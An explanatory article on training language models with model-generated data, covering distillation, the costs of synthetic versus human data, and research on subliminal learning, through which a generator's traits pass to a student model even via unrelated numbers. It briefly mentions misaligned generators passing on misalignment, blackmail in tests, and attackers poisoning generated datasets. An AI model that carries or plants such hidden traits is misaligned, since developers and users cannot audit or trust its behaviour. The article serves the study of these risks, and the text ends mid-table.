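# The risks of training on model-generated data, and the cost of using several generators

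## What model-generated training data is and what can go wrong with it

Model-generated training data, or synthetic data, is text, code or other material that one AI model produces and developers use to train another. It is now commonly used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because usable human text is running short and partly because paying people to write more costs far more than generating it. A model trained this way can pick up factual errors that its developers didn't intend it to learn. It can also pick up the generating model's habits, preferences or kinds of misconduct, even from text that seems unrelated to them.

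### From one prompt to a trained student

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a vast amount of general text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then usually train the base model on example prompts paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People used to write most of those answers, but now another model often does. The model that writes the answers is the generator (many papers say "teacher"), and the model that trains on them is the student.

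Suppose a company wants to train a gardening assistant, the student, on replies written by another model, the generator. One prompt asks what to do about tomato leaves that are turning yellow. The generator replies that yellow lower leaves usually mean too much water, advises letting the soil dry out, and recommends a particular brand of fertiliser. The company stores the prompt and reply as one training example and collects 50,000 more like it. Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability it gives to each next token in the replies. After a few passes through the data, the student gives sound advice on tomatoes, but it also recommends the same fertiliser to someone who asks about roses.

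Nobody at the company wanted that last part. A trait is a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a preference, a false belief or a readiness to blackmail people in tests. An inherited trait is one that the student acquires from the generator's output without anyone intending it. The fertiliser trait is easy to catch, since a search for the brand name would find the offending answers. Subliminal learning is much harder to deal with. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes how it passes on a trait through data that looks unrelated or even random, so that a standard audit of the data would miss it.

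### Copying text and copying probabilities

Fine-tuning on a generator's answers is one form of distillation, which trains a student model to imitate either a generator's outputs or its next-token probabilities. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between these two targets, which is easiest to see at a single token.

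After writing "usually mean too much" in the tomato reply, the generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, for example 0.80 to "water", 0.15 to "sun" and 0.05 to "fertiliser". A developer who can read these probabilities can train the student on all of them. Training then minimises a divergence between the two models' predictions, most commonly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)], where q(v) is the generator's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It reaches zero only when the student matches the generator on "sun" and "fertiliser" as well as on "water". If the developer has only the finished text, the student can learn only from the token that appeared, and the formula reduces to −log p(water), the loss used in ordinary SFT.

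When the generator is a commercial model, the student is usually trained on its text, because the developer can't see the probabilities behind it. Text is a noisier signal than the probabilities, so the student learns from it more slowly. But over enough samples "water" appears 80% of the time and "sun" 15%, and the student drifts toward the same distribution. A tendency too slight to notice in any one answer can therefore still be present across 50,000 of them.

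The student in the tomato example is also trained only on text the generator wrote in advance. It is never trained to continue its own, possibly flawed, sentences, which it later has to do. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the generator scores each token. This requires keeping the generator in the training loop, whereas developers can store, filter and pass on a fixed set of answers.

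### Rephrasing, answering, judging

Developers use generators in three main ways, and some leave more room than others for a trait to slip in.

Rephrasing starts from existing text, usually a web page, and has the generator restate it in a form that works better for training. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used prompts such as "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ", and others asking for a table, a tutorial or a mathematical word problem. Their generator, which was tiny by current standards at 1.7 billion weights, turned web pages into 486 billion tokens of new training text. The choice of generator still affects the wording, even though the page supplies the facts. When Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 outputs from each of several small generators, 7,619 of those from Qwen 3, a model by the Chinese company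 Alibaba, opened with the word "Problem:". The outputs of their preferred generator had 1,897 different openings.

A generator determines much more of the text when it writes new answers. It supplies the content, the tone and, if it is a reasoning model, the long working before the answer. Only the prompt comes from outside, and sometimes that is generated too. The tomato example is of this kind, as is most of the data used to turn a base model into an assistant.

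A model can also shape a training set by judging answers. In preference training, the student gets two answers to the same prompt and training shifts it toward the better one, so the answers have to be ranked. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Zephyr, a small model trained on answers that stronger models had written and ranked. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a method that needs no judge. Nine models write the answers, and a coarse ranking of the models by benchmark score determines which model writes which answer. When developers do use a judge model, its biases carry over into the training data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, point to earlier work showing that judge models favour their own text over text by other models or by people.

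### A real set with two generators

Few developers publish exactly which model wrote which training examples. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, did so for its open Olmo 3 models. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists about 2.27 million SFT examples for the version that reasons before it answers. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, answered the prompts on mathematics, science and code, and those with precise, checkable instructions. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered the chat, safety, table and multilingual prompts. Going by the counts for the smaller Olmo model, QwQ-32B wrote the answers for roughly 78% of the examples and DeepSeek R1 for about 12%, and nearly all the rest came from two outside collections. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases that determined which of QwQ-32B's Python programs stayed in the set.

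The filters suggest what the developers expected to inherit. They deleted examples that mentioned other model developers, examples with an excessive number of Chinese characters, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Before training the larger model, they cleaned the data again, removing replies in which the speaker identified itself as a model other than Olmo and irrelevant prompts such as requests for a photo. This second cleaning removed about 14,500 examples. Both rounds targeted features that a filter can find in the text.

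The two generators here were assigned different subjects, which limited how much either could offset the other's quirks. DeepSeek R1 wrote all the answers to the general chat and safety prompts. If it had an odd habit in conversation, the student model saw few examples from QwQ-32B to counteract it.

### How the practice grew

Training on model output predates today's chatbots. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described knowledge distillation, in which a compact model learns to copy the predictions of a more capable one. People continued to write instruction data for some years, however. Natural Instructions, a 2022 collection, held 193,000 examples that all originated with human authors. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the shift to generated instruction data to work such as *Self-Instruct* (2023), which gave a model a small set of human-written tasks and repeatedly prompted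 it to invent new tasks and answer them. *Textbooks Are All You Need*, from the same year, produced highly capable models by training on a mix of human-written and generated text.

General training text also came to include model-generated data a little later. Early models were trained on books and Wikipedia, and later ones on increasingly large crawls of the web. By 2024, the big collections covered most of what a crawler could reach. Developers could get more training text from the same pages by having models rephrase them. Nemotron-CC, a collection published in 2025, contains two trillion rephrased tokens.

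In 2026, Niklaus and colleagues called synthetic data "a standard component" of training. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing the training text for Trinity Large, an open model whose full training mix was 20 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

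Closed laboratories disclose less, but European law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources the summary has to cover. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic confirms that it trained on AI-generated text and images, and that some of this data came from Anthropic models not on the market. Outsiders cannot examine those models for traits. It is hard to establish how many developers do the same. AIAL tracks the summaries on its website *GPAI Training Transparency*, and by late 2026 it had found 80 and listed another 46 models whose summaries it could not find. It grades the summaries for quality but does not count how many report synthetic data.

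### The case for a committee

Some of the risks have been known for years. If each generation of models trains on the output of the last, rare words and unusual cases gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. A model trained on a generator's output can copy its confident style without its accuracy. An attacker who compromises the generator can plant harmful examples in a dataset too large for anyone to read.

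Inherited traits are harder to guard against because nobody knows beforehand what to look for. Even people who assemble a dataset by hand can miss what a model will learn from it. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on a list of bird names, at first overlooking that the names were archaic, and found that it behaved in unrelated conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Using a generator adds another source of surprises. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that both the prompts and the choice of generator affect which traits reach the student.

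Using one generator is cheap and convenient, so developers are inclined to rely on one. Its traits may then spread to every model trained on its output. Using several different generators might dilute those traits, but may cost too much.

The spread can extend beyond one company's products because datasets get reused. Many of the mathematics answers in the Olmo 3 set came from OpenThoughts3, an open collection. QwQ-32B also wrote the original answers in that collection, so anyone who trains on it is training on QwQ-32B's output, even if they never ran the model.

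Dilution depends on the assumption that datasets collected independently for the same task should share the skill they were meant to teach and differ in their unwanted effects. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption for fine-tuning data from any source and expresses it as a countable condition, that strictly more sources must teach the skill than cause any single unwanted behaviour. Four generators that all flatter the user would fail this condition for flattery, however much they differed in other respects.

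A committee is a set of two or more generators of different origin whose outputs make up one training set. In a split committee, only one member answers each prompt. In a selecting committee, all members answer each prompt and a judge or an automatic test picks the answer to keep. In a merging committee, software or another model combines the members' answers into one.

Olmo 3's two main generators form a split committee, divided by subject. Schaffelder and Gatt divided a common set of prompts more evenly among four models of similar size, and compared the resulting data with data from a single model. Narang and colleagues merge their models' predictions at every token, by default keeping only what all the models support. Their models are all fine-tuned copies of one base model, so the experiment does not show what happens when the models come from different developers.

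The objection that several generators take more compute does not apply equally to these designs. A split committee needs no more answers than a single generator would. A selecting committee of four needs four times as many and discards three quarters of them. A committee that merges token by token has to run every member for each token of the final text.

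## What developers save by letting a model write the data

Whether several generators cost too much depends first on what one costs. A small model can write short answers for a tiny fraction of a cent each, though the developer may spend far more on checking them. Long worked solutions from one of the best commercial models are expensive, and many attempts fail.

### Pricing a dataset

Companies that run models for others charge by the token. They set one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and usually a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). A dataset from a single generator then costs

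C = N × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) + J + F

where N is the number of prompts, t_in and t_out are the average input and output tokens per prompt, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. J is the cost of judging the answers and F the cost of filtering them. To get the cost of a usable example, divide C by the number of examples that survive, not by N. If the filters delete half the answers, each remaining one has to carry the cost of two.

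Suppose the gardening company from the previous section sends 50,000 prompts of 100 tokens each and gets a 300-token reply to each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used prices of $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens for a model with 8 billion weights. At those rates the company pays $0.25 for the prompts and $1.20 for the replies.

### The same money spent on people

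Banerjee and colleagues asked whether a developer should spend a fixed budget on human or synthetic data. They trained three students (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on two tasks, replying helpfully in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. The students went through SFT on the better answer in each pair of answers, then preference training on the pairs.

For the synthetic sets, a version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the conversations, the posts and both answers, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, chose between the answers. The human examples came from existing collections. Banerjee and colleagues estimated their cost at $1.30 each, based on an earlier project that had spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers. A synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. At these prices, $100 would buy 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic conversations.

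The measure of success was the win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which another model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred the student's answer to a reference answer. Students trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then their win rates levelled off. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, however, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its answers that broke off in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

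Human data did little at these budgets, since even $1,000 bought only 769 examples. The researchers therefore added a $13,000 tier for human data alone, enough for 10,000 examples. On helpfulness, the best human dataset then beat the best synthetic one for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, it remained behind for all three models. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse at summarising. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 examples and took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to recover.

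Human data also varied a lot in quality. One collection infers people's preferences from Reddit scores, but a comment can score well because it is funny or was seen early, as well as because it gives useful advice. Every student model trained on this collection scored lower on helpfulness than it had before the training.

When Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human examples and the rest on synthetic ones, nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. But splitting the budget this way makes the number of examples from each source very lopsided. For helpfulness, 5% of the budget buys about 64,000 synthetic conversations, while the other 95% buys 9,500 human ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a small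 amount of carefully chosen human data would do better.

A model, gpt-oss-20b, judged all these comparisons. To check its judgments, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so I would put less weight on small differences there. Win rates are also a poor measure of inherited traits, because a student model that mentioned the same fertiliser in every gardening reply could still win most of its comparisons.

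### Where the $1,068 went

The bill for the synthetic data is more lopsided than the formula might suggest.

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates written | 214,528 | 154,432 |
| Examples kept | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Writing | $15.56 | $12.64 |
| Judging | $1,052.67 | $2,111.78 |
| Total | $1,068.23 | $2,124.42 |
| Cost per example kept | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |

Generating the text made up 1.5% of the helpfulness bill, even though the filters removed about half of the output. The filters were simple rules, such as deleting near-duplicates and answers of unusual length, and added nothing to the total.

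Judging cost so much because Qwen3 32B assessed every pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. Each assessment used roughly 390 output tokens, at seven times the generator's price per token. Assessing each pair once would have cost about $33 in total. On average, 92% of the votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority, so one vote would usually have produced the same label. Banerjee and colleagues didn't train students on single-vote labels, so nobody knows how much the other 31 votes improved the students.

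A developer who wants to save money on a set like this should therefore try to reduce the cost of judging first. A second generator of the same size could have written another complete set for only about $16 more, though any extra judging would have cost far more.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the quality of the synthetic data limited how much it could help, since the gains levelled off well before the money ran out. One small generator wrote every example and one judge labelled them all, so each new example plausibly added less that the student hadn't already seen. This explanation is a conjecture, because they varied neither the generator nor the judge. A second generator might raise the limit by adding variety, and a larger one might do so by writing better answers. Researchers have tested the effect of generator size directly, mostly on rephrased web pages.

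### Rephrasing the web

Developers who produce text for general training often run the generator on their own processors and measure the computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, so 100 processors running all day use 2,400 GPU-hours.

Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running 100 Nvidia H100 processors for about six days, to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. Their generator, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion weights and wrote about 33 million tokens per GPU-hour. If a GPU-hour costs $2, a million tokens cost about 6 cents and the whole dataset about $29,000.

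An earlier collection, REWIRE, used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to rephrase web pages into 400 billion tokens. This took about 352,000 GPU-hours, 24 times as many as FinePhrase, and would cost about $700,000 at the same assumed price. The extra spending doesn't seem to have produced better data. Small student models trained on a mixture containing FinePhrase's tables averaged 17.2 points on 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.5 for REWIRE.

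Those two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their generators. To isolate the effect of generator size, Niklaus and colleagues used the same prompt to have five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 turn web pages into mathematical word problems. They then trained student models from scratch on an equal mix of these problems and ordinary web text. The table shows the average benchmark scores for two of the student sizes.

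| Size of generator | Student with 1.2 billion weights | Student with 6.2 billion weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator is clearly too weak. Increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion weights brings no consistent gain, even for a student several times larger than the generator. The 12-billion-weight generator's lead of 0.21 points with the larger student means little, because scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points between runs with different random seeds. Moving to the 12- or 27-billion-weight generator multiplied GPU time by five to ten.

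The prompt mattered much more. With the 1-billion-parameter Gemma as generator and the smaller student, scores ranged from 11.81 for a prompt that extracts knowledge as textbook-like passages to 15.31 for the word-problem prompt.

Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI (2025) place the threshold slightly higher in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, which presents the company's own rephrasing method, BeyondWeb. In one test, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights rephrased the same web text. Student models trained on the results averaged 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.5% without synthetic data. Going from 1 to 3 billion weights therefore added 1.5 points, while going from 3 to 8 billion added only 0.4.

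A generator's own test scores also didn't predict how good its training data would be. Maini and colleagues compared four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest benchmark score, 59.6%, and produced the best training data. Phi-4, which had the highest score at 66.6%, came second. All four datasets gave results within one percentage point of each other, so I wouldn't read much into the order. But the small spread does suggest that a developer choosing a rephraser need not pay for the highest-scoring model.

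The likely reason is that reorganising the facts on a page takes much less knowledge than writing about the subject from memory. Even among small models, training on rewriting may matter more than size. SmolLM2 beat two other generators with 1.7 billion weights, and Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting tasks in its fine-tuning data.

### Limits of a small generator

Some rephrasing tasks are harder, such as the REWIRE prompt, which requires the generator to analyse a document and plan improvements before rewriting it. With it, Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 13.72 from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma and 14.58 from the 4-billion-parameter one. A developer with a complicated prompt should therefore try a somewhat larger model before settling on the cheapest.

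Small generators also make things up. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights to turn documents into questions and answers, among other formats. Only 34.8% of its outputs were faithful to the source. After they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, the figure rose to 96.1%. The classifier that produced both figures also supplied one of the rewards, so the gain may be overstated, but a separate check on the names in the outputs also showed an improvement. A small generator can therefore be good enough, but the developer may have to pay to train it as well as run it.

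Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, is meant for developers who have run out of human text and would otherwise train on it repeatedly. They reward the generator for writing well, staying faithful to the source and producing text that should help the student model at its current stage. When the student stops improving, they retrain the generator and have it write a new batch.

Training the generator took 29 GPU-hours and running it took 89. Together, these 118 hours were 19.2% of the 614 GPU-hours used for a student with 1.1 billion weights. For a student with 400 million weights, the share was 26.7%. The share falls as the student grows because the generator stays the same size while each token of student training takes more computation.

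These shares are low partly because the students trained on the same text many times. For every 2.2 billion tokens of human text, generating synthetic data for the larger student took 29.8 GPU-hours, while training on that many tokens took 19.2. A developer who plans to use each synthetic example once can expect generation to take a much larger share of the compute. With synthetic data, the larger student reached an average accuracy of 55.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.7% from repeating the human text until progress stopped.

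### When a large generator earns its price

For new reasoning, difficult code or tasks that take many steps, the generator has to work out an answer that the prompt doesn't contain, and a weak generator often can't.

The most direct evidence comes from *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a paper on training a model to write proofs that software is correct. Verus, a tool for programs in the Rust language, checks the proofs. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, was trained on two datasets. A fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the first, which contains 6.9 million programs with proofs, most of them short. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the second, which contains only 4,557 examples but includes the agent's reasoning, failed attempts and corrections.

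The untrained student solved 10% of 560 hard tasks from real software systems, with 100 attempts allowed at each. Training on the millions of programs alone raised this to 15%, training on the expensive Claude examples alone raised it to 35%, and training on both raised it to 39%. On 150 easy, small textbook-style programs, the student did better after training on the millions of programs (79%) than on the Claude examples (47%).

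This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generator size, because the Claude examples also contained much longer reasoning and some came from real systems, although not the ones in the test. A weaker agent might have provided some of the same benefit if it could have finished enough of the proofs.

Even Claude often failed, completing proofs for 871 of 2,000 synthetic programs in one try each and succeeding in 524 of its 867 runs on real system tasks. More than half of all the runs produced no finished proof, and the developer pays for those too. Judging was simple because Verus accepts only correct proofs, so the developer did not have to pay a model for 32 judgments.

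Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at the time. At those prices, the 50,000 gardening replies would have cost $240 instead of $1.45, and an agent's record of a difficult proof would cost more per example because it is far longer. The developer saves money by using the trained student in place of Claude. With several rounds of debugging, the student solved 49% of the system tasks at $0.61 per task, while Claude without debugging solved 46% at $8.04. A developer with thousands of proofs to write could quickly recover the cost of expensive training data, but one with a few dozen might as well use Claude directly.

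Developers can also take a middle course, using a large model to teach small generators that then write most of the data. *It's All Training* used this method for its SYNTH dataset. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, supplied examples for fine-tuning two smaller models, one to write questions about Wikipedia passages and the other to write reasoning and answers. These two models then generated most of the roughly 80 billion tokens, which took about 4,000 GPU-hours by Niklaus and colleagues' count. *It's All Training* chose the smaller generators partly by skill. For arithmetic, it used Qwen3 8B, which was more accurate at mathematics than the larger Gemma 3 12B.

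The reasoning in SYNTH mainly helped with open-ended questions. When the team removed it and retrained a student with 600 million weights, accuracy on these questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, with the largest losses in truthfulness and specialised reasoning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, going from 42.2% to 41.8%.

Training small generators on a frontier model's examples limits spending on the frontier model, because the developer pays for the examples only once, however much text the small generators write. It also makes the origin of the data harder to trace, because the frontier model writes little or none of the final text. The small generators may still have picked up its traits from the examples, along with its skills.

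## How a trait passes from the generator to the trained model

Comparing generators on price and quality doesn't show a developer which traits their data will pass on. That depends on how a trait is transmitted. Some traits are visible in the generator's answers, while others appear only as hints from which the student generalises. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it. These differences matter when choosing a generator, because a trait that is visible in the text can pass to any student, while subliminal learning works best when the generator and student are closely related models.

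### Traits that show in the text

The gardening assistant learned to recommend its fertiliser brand by imitation. If the brand appears in a third of a student model's training replies, the student will tend to recommend it about that often. This holds whatever model family the student belongs to, because the brand is named in the training text.

Students also generalise beyond their examples. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, far outside programming. Mild or related examples in a generated dataset could have a similar effect. For instance, replies that never name the fertiliser but repeatedly criticise compost might leave the student with much the same leaning.

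Hints of this kind can be very faint. In an experiment called phantom transfer, Andrew Draganov and colleagues told a generator to favour a subject such as the United Kingdom and had it answer ordinary instructions. They deleted answers that mentioned the subject, using fixed rules and a judge model that had been told what to look for. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when they belonged to a different model family from the generator. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports such transfers for Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan through normal-looking text.

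Later investigators found that the surviving answers contained traces of the preference, which human readers and judge models could often identify. Feng and colleagues report results consistent with this. Phantom transfer therefore looks more like generalisation from weak hints than a signal without meaning. This would explain why it crosses between model families, since any competent model can pick up a warm tone toward Britain.

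### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers give the generator a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation) that gives it a preference for cats. They ask it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and keep only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these answers, leaving out the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy names cats far more often than before.

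Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5 7B. It also appeared when the generator wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and a misaligned generator could pass on its misalignment. It did not appear when the generator and the student came from different base models, so they proposed that it depends on shared initialisation, meaning that both models start from the same weights.

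### Why a shared starting point matters

The clearest demonstration uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. Both sets are computed from the same hidden layers. Researchers train the generator on images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. They then start the student from the same initial weights as the generator and train it to match the generator's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student's training includes no images of digits, yet it learns to recognise them far better than chance.

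*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens, and its core argument takes three lines of algebra.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss on the trait, which here is the error in reading digits. Suppose the generator takes one small training step to reduce L. Its weights change by

Δ = −a ∇L(θ₀)

where a is the step size and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

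This change also affects the generator's output on unrelated inputs. For a small step, that output shifts by JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the unrelated outputs with respect to the weights. The student is still at θ₀ and trains to close the gap, by minimising half the squared difference between its output and the generator's. Its first step is

s = b JᵀJΔ

where b is the student's step size. J converts a change in weights into a change in outputs, and its transpose Jᵀ converts an error in the outputs back into a change in weights.

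The last line gives the effect of the student's step on the trait loss, to a first approximation:

∇L(θ₀) · s = −(b/a) ‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student's step either lowers the loss on the trait or leaves it unchanged, even though the student trained on something else. Li and colleagues derive the corresponding result for the student's digit scores.

The square appears only because both models have the same J. If the student started from different weights, its own matrix would replace one of the two Js, and the product could be positive or negative. Most of the gap between the two models' outputs would also reflect their different starting points rather than the trait.

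A shared start isn't enough if JΔ is zero, which happens when the change doesn't affect the unrelated outputs. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this on ordinary networks as well as quantum ones. They trained a generator to read digits and recognise clothes, but taught it to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained a student to copy only the generator's digit scores on pictures of digits. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, the confusion didn't pass to the student. In a narrow network of a simpler design, the student confused the two about 41% as often as the generator did, and this share fell as the network got wider.

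The algebra also covers only the first step, and real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the digit experiment through the whole of training. At each step they compared the direction in which the student was moving with the direction that would improve its digit reading. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This slight alignment was enough to bring the student to 55% accuracy. When they removed it at every step, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing, while the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

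This argument fits the number experiments with language models less well. A generator that is prompted to love cats has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. The system prompt instead changes the model's internal computation as it processes text, and the second explanation starts from that change.

### Steering vectors

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can often shift a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the cat prompt acts on the generator much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers the generator writes under that prompt builds a similar vector into the student.

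The generator's vector is the average change in its activations when the cat prompt replaces a neutral one. The student's vector is the average change in its activations from before to after fine-tuning, with a neutral prompt both times. The two vectors became steadily more alike during training, while the vectors of students trained on neutral numbers showed almost no similarity to the generator's.

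Blank and colleagues then intervened on each vector. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it favour the animal, and undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the preference. When they cancelled the generator's vector while the generator wrote the numbers, the data passed on almost none of the preference. Adding the generator's vector without any cat prompt produced data that did pass it on.

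The account also explains why some preferences don't transfer. The vector couldn't make Qwen2.5 7B favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. Transfer between model families should also be weak, because a direction that represents cats in Qwen has no particular meaning in another model.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers further support. Across 30 students with six traits, the student's shift had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the effect of its generator's system prompt. But the students moved only 26% of the way along that direction, and Blank and colleagues say a single vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

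The student may end up with a trait related to the generator's instead of the exact same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) had generators favour one of 30 colours, cities or animals, and measured how much students came to favour every other item on the list. In 75% of cases, the student's preference for another item, usually a closely related one, rose more than its preference for the generator's favourite. For example, a generator that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tests a student only for the generator's exact trait could miss this change.

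### How small leanings add up

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trace the process from single examples to the finished student. They begin with what they call the preference gap of a response r to a prompt p:

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

Suppose a generator gives the number 437 a probability of 1.2% with the owl prompt and 1.0% without it. The gap between the two log-probabilities is log 1.2, or about 0.18. Other numbers have negative gaps, but the prompted generator samples numbers with positive gaps more often. The average gap over its output is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative, so the data as a whole lean toward the trait.

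Each example pushes the student slightly along a direction associated with the trait, mixed with unrelated noise. Liu and colleagues prove that the student must drift toward the trait if the accumulated pushes outweigh the accumulated noise. In Qwen and Llama students, the gap of a single example only weakly predicted its immediate effect, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each, the group's average gap correlated with drift after 200 steps at 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging by itself raises correlations, which accounts for some of the difference, but the result is consistent with the small, persistent lean in the digit experiment.

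The signal probably lies in different features of the numbers for different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the simplest possibility, that the generator uses some numbers more often. They counted how often each number came first in the generator's answers. Then they built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, so no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours. Training on the artificial sequences reproduced 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models with 160 million weights, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models with 1 billion weights.

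In earlier experiments, however, shuffling the numbers across all of a generator's answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, even though it preserved the numbers' frequencies. Order and context seem to matter more than frequency in those models. Where frequencies do carry the trait, no single example looks suspicious, so reading the dataset line by line won't reveal it.

### Generators from another family

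Hadley and Gultepe argue that a trait passes only if the generator and student share an initialisation. In their explanation, the generator acts almost like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers, and only a student with the same accidental structure can recover the preference from them. Tang and colleagues tested this requirement directly, using collections of models that differ from one another in known ways. They trained thousands of students on numbers from generators with a favourite animal, and trained control students the same way on numbers from generators without one.

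The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median gain over the matched control, in percentage points, among those students only.

| Generator and student | Beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
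| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

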